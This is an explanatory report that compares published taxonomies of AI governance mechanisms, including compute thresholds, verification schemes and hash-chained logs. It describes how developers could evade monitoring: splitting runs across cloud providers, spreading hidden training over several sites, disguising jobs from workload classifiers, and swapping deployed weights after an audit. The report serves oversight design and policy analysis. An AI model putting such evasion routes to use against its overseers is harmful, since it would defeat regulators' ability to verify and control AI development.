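# Classifying AI governance mechanisms: observability, verification, data provenance and training-process controls

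## What is an AI governance mechanism, and why classify them?

An AI governance mechanism is a tool or procedure that helps someone set, check or enforce a rule about how people develop or use artificial intelligence. Examples include a cloud company's record of who rented its chips, a chip that stops working without a valid licence, a cryptographic proof that a training run followed a declared recipe, and a published summary of training data. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) describe AI governance more broadly as the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI. They say technical tools can help people identify where intervention is needed, choose between policies, and enforce policies that they could not otherwise enforce.

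### How developers make a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. At the start of training the weights are random and the output is noise. For a language model, the developer collects a great deal of text and splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The training program feeds a batch of tokens through the network (the forward pass), compares the network's predictions of each next token with the real one, and computes a single number, the loss, for how wrong the predictions were. A backward pass then works out how a small change in each weight would alter the loss. The list of those sensitivities is the gradient, and the program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form the update is

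w(t+1) = w(t) − η · ∇L(w(t))

where w(t) stands for the weights after step t, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the step size. Training repeats this gradient update a very large number of times.

Hardware fails during long training runs, so developers regularly save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, mainly so that they can restart a run after a crash. A series of checkpoints also provides a record of how the model developed, and several proposals for checking training depend on that record.

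In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the network learns to predict text from a huge general collection. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model produces answers or takes actions, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and gradient updates make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developer can also score a second quantity, such as how often the output is harmful, and try to keep it low while the reward rises. Finally, in deployment, the developer loads the finished weights onto servers that answer users' queries (this use of a trained model is called inference) or publishes the weights for others to run. Other companies may then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data.

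Someone who receives a model's finished weights can run and test the model, but the weights file doesn't list the training data or record how much computation the training used. A user who sends queries to a company's servers also can't easily tell which weights are running there. Most AI governance mechanisms exist to provide some of this missing information.

### Compute and the thresholds in law

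Lawmakers have so far focused mainly on compute, the processing used to train or run a model. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons for this focus: large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and operations can be counted. Data and algorithms are harder to detect, restrict and count. A developer can also estimate compute before training begins, when nobody can yet test what the model will do.

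The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out two ways of making the estimate. One works from the hardware:

C = N · L · H · U

Here C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of a chip in operations per second, and U the share of that peak which the run achieves. One worked example takes a language model that used 370,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia's H100, with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second. At 50% utilisation the result is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The other method works from the model:

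C ≈ 6 · P · D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The factor of six comes from the roughly two operations per weight per token on the forward pass and four on the backward pass. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

The EU's AI Act sets its most important threshold at 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute, which 10,000 H100 chips would reach in a little over three weeks on the hardware assumptions above. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model trained with more compute than that is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and so counts as posing systemic risk. The 2026 amendments did not change the threshold, which appears in the consolidated text of 27 July on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* page. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must notify the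 Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that its model will meet it. The provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It may argue that its model is less capable than would be expected from the compute used, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

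Even a plain number needs interpretation. The guidelines require a developer that generates 100 synthetic training samples and keeps the best ten to count the computation for all 100, unless the data is publicly accessible. They exclude evaluations and research experiments that only inform the staff. They also exclude the training of a "parent" model whose knowledge the developer distils into a new one, so two models of similar ability can have different official totals. The guidelines accept an error margin of 30%, so a provider that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

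A larger difficulty is that training compute tracks capability less closely than it once did. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, cites models that gain ability by computing for longer when they are used, and training on data generated by other models. The study still treats training compute as the best proxy available before deployment, but would use it only to pick out the ten to twenty most advanced models for scrutiny. The fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP does that less and less well. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that observers expected tens of models to pass it within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. The United States set a higher reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023,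 which a later order revoked in January 2025.

### Rule, mechanism and institution

The EU threshold illustrates three things that discussions of AI governance often confuse: the rule, the mechanism and the institution. The rule requires a provider whose model passes 10^25 FLOP to notify the authorities and take on further duties. The mechanism is whatever helps someone comply with the rule or check compliance. At present it consists of an estimate by formula, a record of the assumptions behind the estimate, and a notice to the European Commission. The institution is the body with authority to apply the rule, here the Commission acting through its AI Office, which has had the power to fine since 2 August 2026.

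Any of the three can change without the others changing. The AI Office could ask cloud companies for signed usage reports and keep the same threshold, and those reports could also serve an export-control rule. Changing the institution changes how reliable a mechanism must be on its own. A national regulator can compel documents and punish lies, but a foreign government that wants assurance under a treaty may be able to do neither. A figure that satisfies the regulator may therefore be of little use to the foreign government.

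In the EU case, the mechanism is the weak part. Ansari compared the EU, US and UK arrangements and found that all of them relied on developers' self-reported figures. No jurisdiction had an independent technical way to confirm the reported total or to check that a developer had disclosed every relevant run. Erben and colleagues rightly treat these as separate problems. To test a declared figure, an inspector can compare the hardware estimate with the estimate from parameters and tokens. To rule out undeclared runs, the inspector has to search for undisclosed computation, for instance by monitoring large clusters of chips or protecting whistleblowers.

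Work on such checks borrows two terms from cryptography. The prover is the party that makes a claim, and the verifier is the party that checks it. In the EU example, the developer is the prover and the AI Office is the verifier, but other parties can fill these roles. Ansari (2026) stresses in *Beyond Training* that the company that trains a model is often not the one that serves it to users, and that a third company may have fine-tuned it. When a user wants to know which model is answering, the user is the verifier and the company running the servers is the prover. A good mechanism has to work even though the prover usually wants to keep some things secret for ordinary commercial reasons, such as its weights or data, and may also have a reason to cheat.

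### Four kinds of mechanism, and enforcement

Observability is the ability to see what a developer or system is doing, through logs, monitoring and audits. Some authors call it monitoring or visibility. For example, if a company trains a model over three months on a rented cluster, a regulator who wants to know what happened could consult the cloud provider's records of chip-hours, power draw and network traffic, which providers already collect for billing. The incident reports that the AI Act requires are another example. Even detailed records can be wrong, because their reliability depends on whoever keeps them.

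Verification tests whether a particular claim is true without relying on the word of the party that makes it. If the company declares that it used 8 × 10^24 FLOP, a verifier might rerun selected stretches of training from saved checkpoints, or inspect a signed record from the chips of what code they ran. Verification is narrower than observability because a successful check may show the regulator nothing about the run except that the claim is true.

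Data provenance covers where the training data came from, what the developer did to it and which model it trained. The AI Act requires providers to publish a summary of their training content. This is a limited form of provenance because the provider writes the summary and can describe the data in general terms. A fuller form would link specific files to a specific training run.

Training-process controls restrict what a training run can do while it is under way. Logs, proofs and provenance records, by contrast, can describe a run without restraining it. A developer might write a limit into the training objective, so that the program maximises reward while keeping a measure of unwanted behaviour below a set level. The developer might also require a named person's approval before a run continues past a certain checkpoint.

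Enforcement means preventing, stopping or penalising a breach. Fines and orders to withdraw a model are familiar forms, and engineers have also proposed chips that halt after a permitted number of operations. Even a complete log of a forbidden training run does not stop the run, and a valid proof that the developer broke the rule has no effect until some institution acts on it. Training-process controls are closest to enforcement because they can also prevent an outcome, but a developer can remove a limit it sets for itself. Such a limit becomes enforcement only when somebody else can impose it or punish its removal.

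### What a taxonomy needs and what it is for

A taxonomy classifies things by a stated principle. A taxonomy of governance mechanisms might group them by the function they perform, the object they act on (data, chips, the model) or the stage of development at which they apply. If it mixes these principles, its categories can overlap. For example, a chip that signs a statement about its own code is both a hardware mechanism and a verification mechanism. The four kinds above mix principles to some degree, since observability and verification are functions, provenance concerns an object, and training-process controls belong to a stage. Some tools will therefore fit under two headings, but the four kinds are still useful because each corresponds to a question that people ask when they write and apply rules.

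Categories need clear boundaries because a count of the tools in each one means little if two careful readers would sort the same tool differently. Coverage also matters, because readers can't tell whether a missing mechanism was omitted or doesn't exist. Published schemes meet these standards to varying degrees. For example, Reuel and colleagues sort open technical problems by capacity and by target, and state that their capacities are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive.

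Classifying AI governance mechanisms takes more work than listing them. Ansari argues for it in the hardware study because policy papers mention "on-chip metering" or "hardware kill switches" alongside cloud billing records, although the records exist today and the metering would need years of development. Sorting tools by function and then rating them side by side makes this difference clear. It also helps regulators compare substitutes. Billing records and on-chip counters both measure compute, so a regulator who lacks one can ask how well the other would work, and against what kinds of cheating.

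Classifying mechanisms also reveals gaps. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari sorted the EU, US and UK compute thresholds by the stage they address and found that none attached any obligation to inference. A developer can exploit this gap. In Ansari's example, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training when the model answers in a single pass might need only 10^24 if the model samples many answers or reasons at length when a user asks, and the second model would fall well below the EU threshold.

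For legislators, the most important use of a taxonomy is matching tools to rules, but it can mislead readers who assume that every category with entries contains a working tool. Reuel and colleagues warn that many of the tools they catalogue are hypothetical, and they don't claim that anyone can build them. They add that some would be dangerous if misused. For example, hardware that reveals the secret development of a very large model could also be used to spy on individuals who use the same hardware for legitimate purposes.

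### A rule with four clauses

Matching is easiest to think about with a definite rule in view. Imagine, then, a regulator that permits a company to deploy a model only if four things are true:

1. Training used no more than a set amount of compute.
2. A named dataset was excluded from training.
3. A measured safety cost stayed under a set limit during reinforcement learning.
4. The deployed model is the one that the auditors examined.

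The rule is hypothetical, but each clause resembles something that regulators or developers might want. The first clause caps model size, so it goes further than the EU threshold, which permits models of any size but adds duties above a certain point. The dataset in the second clause might be a collection of dangerous biological sequences, and the clause covers every stage of training, including any fine-tuning before release. The safety cost in the third could be the share of the model's answers that a separate classifier marks as harmful. This clause applies throughout reinforcement learning, so a low figure at the end would not be enough. The fourth concerns whether the deployed model is the one that was audited, since the company could load different weights onto its servers after the audit, through fraud or a routine update.

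## Which classifications have been proposed?

Since 2020, researchers have classified AI governance mechanisms by criteria including the part of AI development they involve, the power they give policymakers, and the claim they help to check. The choice usually depends on the intended readers, who range from AI companies to research funders and treaty negotiators. For example, the label for a log of training compute changes from one scheme to the next. Such a log records which chips a developer used, for how many hours, and how many operations the run took in total. A regulator could use it to apply a cap on training compute, such as the one in the first clause of the hypothetical rule above.

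### The first schemes

The earliest of the main schemes comes from *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), which grew out of a workshop in April 2019. By then many AI companies had published ethics principles, but outsiders had no good way to tell whether the companies followed them. The paper proposed that developers instead make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can make more or less likely. It uses "verifiable" more loosely than computer science does, where formal verification means mathematical proof.

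"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" sorts ten mechanisms by whether they involve institutions, software or hardware. Institutional mechanisms shape the incentives of the people who build AI. They include third-party audits, red-team exercises (in which testers try to make a system misbehave), rewards for people who find bias or safety flaws, and the sharing of incident reports. Software mechanisms provide evidence about specific AI systems. They include audit trails, privacy-preserving machine learning and interpretability, which is research into how a model arrives at its outputs. The hardware mechanisms are secure chips, precise measurement of compute, and funding for academics' computing, so that people outside the industry can test companies' claims about large models. The list isn't meant to be complete, because the authors chose topics that they knew well and for which a workshop had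 found practical next steps.

"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" (2020) sorts mechanisms into institutional, software and hardware, but a log of training compute fits under two of these headings. The paper lists compute measurement as a hardware mechanism and recommends that at least one AI lab estimate in great detail the computing power behind a single project. It lists audit trails, which capture important information about how a system was developed, as a software mechanism, and a compute log could easily form part of one. This classification helps an organisation decide which specialists it needs, but it is less useful to a regulator, who wants to know what a mechanism would establish and for whom.

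Four years later, several of the same people sorted mechanisms by what they allow policymakers to do. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that the properties that make compute attractive to regulators can strengthen three capacities. Advanced chips are easy to detect, restrict and count, and a few firms control the key steps in their supply chain. Visibility is the ability to track and assess the development and use of advanced AI. Allocation is the ability to influence who builds which AI systems, and when. Enforcement is the ability to ensure that people comply with rules.

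The paper illustrates each capacity with four mechanisms. The visibility mechanisms are estimates of AI capability from public information about compute, mandatory reports of training compute, an international register of AI chips, and privacy-preserving monitoring of computing jobs. The allocation mechanisms are much broader policies, such as speeding up beneficial uses of AI, spreading development across countries, changing the overall pace of progress, or founding a joint international project. The enforcement mechanisms include physical limits on the connections between chips, to cap the size of a cluster, and a requirement that several parties approve a risky training run. The paper's authors disagreed about which of the twelve mechanisms, if any, would be desirable.

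In this scheme, a compute log counts as a visibility mechanism because it is a form of mandatory reporting. The scheme has no separate category for verification, so the log would count even if the developer compiled it alone and nobody checked it. A government that suspects cheating would have to separate reported figures from confirmed ones within the visibility category.

### Capacities and targets

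Most schemes have to sort mechanisms either by function or by the object they act on, but Reuel and colleagues do both, in a grid. The rows are capacities. Assessment is the ability to evaluate AI systems and their effects on society. Access is the ability to interact with a system, including its internal workings, and to obtain data about it without an unacceptable loss of privacy. Verification means checking claims about a system's development, behaviour or safety, and security means protecting its components against theft, tampering and unauthorised use. The columns are targets: data, compute, models and algorithms, and deployment. Reuel and colleagues adapted these targets from categories that Bommasani and colleagues introduced in 2023.

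The sixteen cells contain 32 problem areas. In the verification row, for example, the data cell covers checking which data a developer used for training, and the compute cell covers checking where chips are and what they have been computing. Two more capacities apply to all four targets. Operationalisation means turning legal requirements and policy goals into technical procedures or standards. Ecosystem monitoring tracks changes in AI development and its effects, and includes forecasts, supply-chain maps and estimates of environmental impact.

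The grid is for technical researchers and their funders. One table in the paper lists the problems by the background a researcher would need, such as cryptography or hardware engineering. Because the entries are unsolved problems, an area with one entry in its cell may be in better condition than an area with three.

A compute log belongs in the compute column, but its row depends on how it is used. Suppose a cloud company's records don't describe what a customer was doing, and a regulator uses them to work out whether the job was a training run large enough to report. That is workload classification, which comes under assessment. If the customer has declared a compute total and the regulator uses the same records to check it, the task comes under verification. The grid handles this difference better than the two earlier schemes do. It handles enforcement less well because enforcement has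 no row of its own. Chips that cannot run beyond a permitted amount of computation appear under security, next to tamper-resistant hardware.

Reuel and colleagues make two decisions about scope that leave out much of what falls under training-process controls. First, they do not treat organisational processes as targets, because they consider the difficulties these raise mostly non-technical. Where a process does raise a technical problem, they discuss it under the nearest target. For example, they discuss opt-outs under data, because a developer can respect a writer's wish to opt out of training only if it can find the writer's work in the dataset. Second, they exclude technical work that directly makes AI systems safer or more robust, except where it supports governance.

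A rule that a named person must approve each stage of a training run is an organisational process. A limit on harmful outputs, written into the training objective, is work that directly makes a system safer. Both therefore fall mostly outside the grid. The closest entry is "shared model governance" in the security row, where several parties jointly control a model. The exclusions make sense in an agenda meant to keep technical governance research distinct from safety research. But anyone who used the grid as a full list of governance mechanisms would miss some of the controls that act on a model most directly.

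### A map built from existing documents

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, derives its categories from mitigations that had already been collected. It defines a mitigation as an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk, and takes 831 of them from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025. The documents include the *International AI Safety Report*, a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed.

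The researchers began with four of the documents, grouped the mitigations by theme, and gave considerable weight to the categories that the documents already used. They then noted which mitigations did not fit, revised the scheme, and tried it on one more document. They went through this cycle three times before classifying the rest. Along the way they experimented with five sorting principles:

- the stage of risk management, such as identifying or assessing a risk
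- the stage of the AI system's life, from design to use
- the actor who carries out the mitigation or is affected by it
- the particular risk that the mitigation addresses
- whether the mitigation acts on the technical system or on people and organisations

The researchers chose to classify mitigations by both life stage and whether they were technical or human measures, and added that the other principles could also produce useful taxonomies. They had hoped to use language models for much of the extraction and sorting. The models missed some mitigations, merged others and occasionally invented new ones, so the researchers audited the whole database by hand.

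The resulting classification has four categories and 23 subcategories. Governance and oversight controls include safety committees, whistleblower protections, and commitments to pause under stated conditions. Technical and security controls include the protection of model weights, training that aligns a model with human intentions, and labels for AI-generated content. Operational process controls, the largest category with 295 mitigations, include testing, data governance, and incident response. Transparency and accountability controls mainly involve disclosure but also include access for outside researchers.

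The researchers could place 815 of the 831 mitigations (98%) in their categories. This is weaker evidence for the scheme than it sounds, because they had revised the categories to fit some of the same documents and had deliberately made the scheme less coherent so that it would cover more. The number of entries in a category is also a poor guide to its importance because, as the researchers point out, it depends on what the 13 documents happened to mention and where the category boundaries lie.

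Ready Research's *AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy* has two subcategories that cover compute logs. It lists "compute resource disclosures" under system documentation and "reporting large training runs" under risk disclosure. Publishing a compute total in a model's technical description would therefore count as system documentation, while sending the same number to a government would count as risk disclosure. An audit of that number would count as testing, which is in a different main category.

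The MIT scheme covers the training-process controls that Reuel and colleagues leave out. It gives alignment training its own subcategory and lists authorisation by several parties as an example of board oversight. It covers these controls because it includes almost anything an organisation might do about risk. Carbon-offset programmes and limits on executives' shareholdings appear alongside audits, although neither would help anyone check a claim about a training run.

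The MIT researchers have changed their taxonomy little since its first release. A paper version from December 2025 with the same main title, *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), calls the taxonomy "preliminary" instead of "draft". The online database, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How can we reduce the risks of AI?*, still lists 831 mitigations from 13 source documents. A newer project by the MIT group and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) classifies laws and policies, so it doesn't replace the earlier map of mechanisms. The two groups have mapped more than 1,000 governance documents to taxonomies of risks, actors, industries and stages of development, according to CSET's notice *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026).

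### Schemes for international agreements

Parties to an AI treaty would need assurance that other states are not cheating, even though those states have intelligence services and control their own data centres. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) classify mechanisms by the claims that a suspicious government would want to check. They define a verification mechanism as a process or tool that gives one party greater confidence that another is following agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. They reviewed the literature and spoke with experts to collect mechanisms for three policy goals: locating AI chips, confirming that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and confirming that the results of a model evaluation are authentic. They chose these goals to show the range of available methods, and do not claim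 that a treaty should adopt them.

Mechanisms that serve the same goal can be very different. To locate chips, inspectors could visit data centres, count the hardware and install cameras, or servers at known locations could verify roughly where each chip is from how quickly it responds. Sorting by component would put these two methods far apart, but for a treaty negotiator they are substitutes. The paper stresses that physical access can often take the place of a technology that is not ready. It discusses some mechanisms separately, such as staff interviews and whistleblower programmes, because they serve so many goals.

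A compute log belongs under the second goal, as part of what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. A data centre records everything its chips do, a verifier checks the record, and the data centre then demonstrates that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. The log therefore helps to show that a violation did not happen, which a report of a single training run cannot do. For example, a data centre with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours available over 90 days. If the verifier can confirm legitimate work for 21 million of them, 600,000 are unexplained. Even at the chips' full rated speed, those hours would supply only about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, too little for a secret run of 10^25. But five data centres with the same remainder could together exceed 10^25, and Scher and Thiergart regard training spread across several sites as one of the main difficulties for this method.

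*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification mainly by whether the activity is declared or hidden. The RAND working paper is based on a literature review and 18 expert interviews, and was published before formal peer review. For declared uses of compute, a verifier has to confirm that models and outputs were produced as claimed, and that the models, data and code have the required properties. To rule out undeclared uses, the verifier has to account for the activity of known data centres and then establish that no hidden ones exist. Similarly, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check the nuclear material that a state has declared and look for signs of material that it has not.

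The classification crosses these four subgoals with six "layers" of evidence. One layer consists of security features built into AI chips. Two more use separate devices: network taps that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power use. The other three, which depend on people, are whistleblower programmes, interviews of personnel and national intelligence. In principle, a complete version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself.

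Baker and colleagues divide sources of evidence into layers that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. If a chip's manufacturer has hidden a flaw in its security features, for instance, the chip's own log may be false while a power meter outside the chip still gives a correct reading. A compute log can belong to more than one layer, depending on how it is produced. The chips could generate it themselves, or a verifier could add up the declared jobs and compare the total with an estimate from sensor readings. Negotiators should therefore ask how a log was produced before counting it as independent support for other evidence.

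Neither scheme has a category for enforcement. Scher and Thiergart set it aside, while Baker and colleagues advise caution about verification tools that could also disable chips and suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. Both schemes also concentrate on large quantities of compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and Thiergart wrote their report, has begun to look beyond large-scale compute. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a paper that sets out nearly thirty mechanisms for verifying restrictions on AI research itself, where much of what verifiers must monitor is people's work.

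### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Both taxonomies that Ansari published in 2026 include verification and enforcement. For the hardware taxonomy, Ansari surveyed the hardware-level proposals in the compute-governance literature from 2022 to 2026, merged those that overlapped, and sorted the resulting twenty mechanisms into three functional groups: monitoring, verification and enforcement. Compared with the scheme of Sastry and colleagues, this taxonomy renames visibility as monitoring, keeps enforcement, drops allocation and adds verification.

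The monitoring group contains cloud companies' billing records, software that distinguishes AI training from other jobs, identity checks on customers who rent large amounts of compute, measurement of power consumption, and counters built into the chips. A compute log is a monitoring mechanism whether it comes from billing records or from a counter on the chip. Each mechanism has a function, a readiness rating on a four-point scale, and a description of how an adversary might defeat it.

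Ansari applied the same three functions and the same scale to mechanisms that operate while a model is answering queries. This second taxonomy also has twenty entries: six for monitoring, seven for verification and seven for enforcement. One verification entry, "chain-of-thought monitorability", has no counterpart in the hardware scheme. It relies on the written reasoning that many models produce before an answer. The taxonomy does not include logs of training compute, because its mechanisms apply after training has ended.

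The identical headings make it easy to look for substitutes across the two stages. However, neither taxonomy covers records of training data or limits in the training objective, which fall between those stages, because one taxonomy begins with hardware and the other with deployment.

### Schemes from engineering, auditing and law

Outside this literature, other professions classify governance mechanisms according to their own working habits. Software engineers, for example, tend to sort them by layer. *Traccia* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four layers: governance of the model, of the pipeline that builds it, of its behaviour while running, and of compliance, where technical records become evidence for regulators. Most of the paper's authors work for the company whose product it presents, and the scheme mainly serves to introduce that product. A compute log would fit best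 in the pipeline layer, with the records of a model's configuration and weights.

Stanford Law School's *From Principles to Practice* takes its vocabulary from auditing. It classifies 48 controls by domain, such as security or documentation, and by function. A preventive control stops a problem from occurring, a detective control reveals it, and a corrective control repairs the damage. A compute log, for example, would be a detective control. Auditors and compliance staff already use this vocabulary, but it has no term for a check that works without trust in the company being audited.

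*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats verification and evaluation (measuring what a model does) as one area because legal texts often combine them, although engineers separate them. A provision counts only if it directs an identified actor to measure or check something specified. A law that ordered a named body to check developers' compute logs would probably count. A duty to carry out an annual audit does not count if the law doesn't say what the audit should examine. This test is stricter than any in the MIT map, whose database can include recommendations that don't say who should check or what they should check.

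### How the schemes compare

No published scheme appears to use observability, verification, data provenance and training-process controls as its four main headings. This grouping combines published ones. Observability corresponds to what Sastry and colleagues call visibility and Ansari calls monitoring. Verification is a separate heading in both Ansari's scheme and that of Reuel and colleagues. Data provenance is narrower than the grid's data column or MIT's data governance subcategory, which both also cover matters such as harmful content. Reuel and colleagues list tracing provenance as one open problem in assessing data.

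Training-process controls have the weakest basis as a separate category. Existing schemes put them in different categories. The MIT scheme treats alignment training as a technical control, while Sastry and colleagues treat approval of training runs by several parties as an enforcement mechanism. The main reason to group them is practical, because they all act while a model is still changing and several of the best-known schemes have no obvious place to compare them.

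The closest published equivalent to the four-part grouping comes from cryptography. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) discusses proofs of training, data provenance and audits together, and mentions proofs that a developer respected certain constraints during training. It presents all of these as uses of zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the data behind it. This grouping therefore excludes ordinary logs, personnel interviews and the training constraints themselves.

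Terms such as verification recur across the schemes, but the schemes share people and sources, so this agreement supports them less than independent agreement would. Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung co-wrote the 2020 report, the 2024 report on compute and the grid of capacities and targets. Lennart Heim contributed to the 2024 report, the grid and the RAND paper. Ansari built on that literature. The MIT map started from a wider range of documents and produced quite different headings.

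| Scheme | Sorting principle | Categories | Method of construction | Purpose | Place of a training-compute log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | Component of AI development | Institutions, software, hardware | Workshop and authors' expertise | Help developers make claims that others can check | Hardware (compute measurement) or software (audit trail) |
| Sastry and colleagues | Capacity that compute gives policymakers | Visibility, allocation, enforcement | Argument from the properties of compute, with examples | Explain how policymakers can use compute | Visibility |
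| Reuel and colleagues | Capacity and target | Six capacities; four targets | Grid, with targets adapted from earlier work | Direct technical research and funding | Assessment or verification of compute |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | Life stage, and technical or human measure | Four categories, 23 subcategories | Repeated clustering of 831 mitigations from 13 documents | Help organisations find ways to reduce risk | System documentation or risk disclosure |
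| Scher and Thiergart | Policy goal | Locate chips, rule out large training runs, authenticate evaluations | Literature review and expert discussions | Show how states could check an agreement | Compute accounting, to rule out large runs |
| Baker and colleagues | Verification subgoal and source of evidence | Four subgoals; six layers | Literature review and 18 expert interviews | Combine independent checks on states | On-chip records, or accounting with external sensors |
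| Ansari (hardware) | Function, with a readiness rating | Monitoring, verification, enforcement | Literature review that merged overlapping proposals | Show policymakers which hardware tools are feasible | Monitoring |
| Ansari (inference) | Function, with a readiness rating | Monitoring, verification, enforcement | Method carried over from the hardware taxonomy | Extend the comparison to models in use | Outside the scheme |

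## What do logs, monitoring and audits show?

A log of training compute usually begins with a cloud company's billing records of chip-hours, power and network traffic. The developer keeps its own records, including checkpoints, training settings and the loss at each step. A regulator could ask for all of these records today, but how much it would learn depends largely on whether it can compare them with other evidence.

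### Records of training

Chip-hours are the closest measure of what the first clause of the hypothetical rule covers. On the earlier assumptions for Nvidia's H100, one chip supplies about 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, so a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours. In the hardware study, Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for cloud companies to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. If the threshold were 10^25 FLOP and the warning came at half of it, a customer that used one company for the whole run would trigger the warning after about 2.8 million chip-hours, but a customer that split the run evenly among three companies would avoid it by using only about 1.9 million at each.

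To catch the second customer, someone would have to combine the three companies' records and show that the same people controlled all three accounts. This is why proposals often pair usage records with identity checks on customers and their owners. Billing records also omit chips that the developer owns.

Power consumption is harder to hide than a rental contract, and data centres already measure it. Ansari cites the language model BLOOM, whose training drew about 150 kilowatts on average. But a climate simulation or a large financial model can draw power just as steadily. Ansari found no published study of how often an inspector relying on power readings alone would mistake such work for AI training.

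Workload classification uses outside signals to try to tell these jobs apart. Researchers train a classifier on labelled records of past jobs, such as the MIT Supercloud Dataset, and then give it measurements from new ones. These measurements can include a whole cluster's power use and network traffic, or how busy a single machine's processor cores and memory are. Citing work by Heim and colleagues on cloud companies as regulatory intermediaries, Ansari reports that classifiers of this kind identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures.

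That result applies to customers who don't disguise their jobs. Nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against customers who make a training run look like something else. Accuracy falls when a customer spreads training across providers. Even with honest customers, the classifiers could raise many false alarms. Suppose a cloud company runs 10,000 large jobs, of which 100 are AI training, and the classifier misclassifies 5% of each kind. It flags 95 training jobs and 495 others, so only about one flag in six is correct. A regulator could use such flags to decide whom to question, but they would be poor evidence of a breach.

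### Records of a model in use

Once a model is in use, the company that runs it can log each request's account, time, model version, and number of input and output tokens. Many models now work as agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using software tools. An agent's log can also show what the agent did by recording every tool call, such as an instruction to run a program or open a web page. The log can include the reasoning trace too, which is the working text that the model generates before it acts or answers, and which may help explain the agent's actions.

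Logs of requests to a deployed model are harder to use for governance than records of training. A large training run usually belongs to one identifiable customer with a long commitment. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari points out that requests to a deployed model are small and extremely numerous, and that other programs often generate them. Identity checks that suit a few large customers are hard to apply to this traffic, and one user can spread activity over many accounts. The logs also reveal what people asked, which raises privacy problems that a total of chip-hours does not.

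The fourth clause of the rule requires the deployed model to be the audited one. A request log is limited evidence of this because the company assigns the "model version" label in the log. If the company loads different weights and keeps the label, the log looks the same.

### Logs that expose later edits

A log is weak evidence if its keeper can rewrite it unnoticed. Hash-chaining makes rewriting detectable. A hash function turns data of any length into a short code, and with a good function nobody can in practice find two different inputs that give the same code. In a hash-chained log, the code for each entry depends on the entry itself and on the previous code:

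h(i) = H(h(i−1), m(i))

where m(i) is the i-th entry, h(i) is its code and H is the hash function. Suppose a developer records its chip-hours, in thousands, for three months: 400, 650 and 520. A real log would use a function such as SHA-256, but a toy rule shows the arithmetic. Multiply the previous code by 7, add the new entry, and keep the remainder after division by 97. The starting code is 0, so the first code is the remainder of 400, which is 12. The second comes from 7 × 12 + 650 = 734, which leaves 55, and the third from 7 × 55 + 520 = 905, which leaves 32.

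| Case | Entries | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Honest log | 400, 650, 520 | 12, 55, 32 |
| Developer later changes the second entry | 400, 350, 520 | 12, 46, 66 |
| First entry is false from the start | 100, 650, 520 | 3, 89, 76 |
| Developer never records the first month | 650, 520 | 68, 26 |

Assume that the developer sends the regulator its final code at the end of the third month. If the log was accurate, that code is 32. If the developer later changes 650 to 350 and hands over the log, the regulator recomputes the chain, gets 66 and knows that somebody has altered an entry. But if the developer had written 100 instead of 400 in the first month, it would have sent 76, and every later check would also produce 76. The checks would also pass if the developer had left the first month out of the log from the start. The chain lets the regulator detect changes made after the code was sent, but only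 an outside source, such as a cloud bill or a power meter, can show that an entry was already false or missing.

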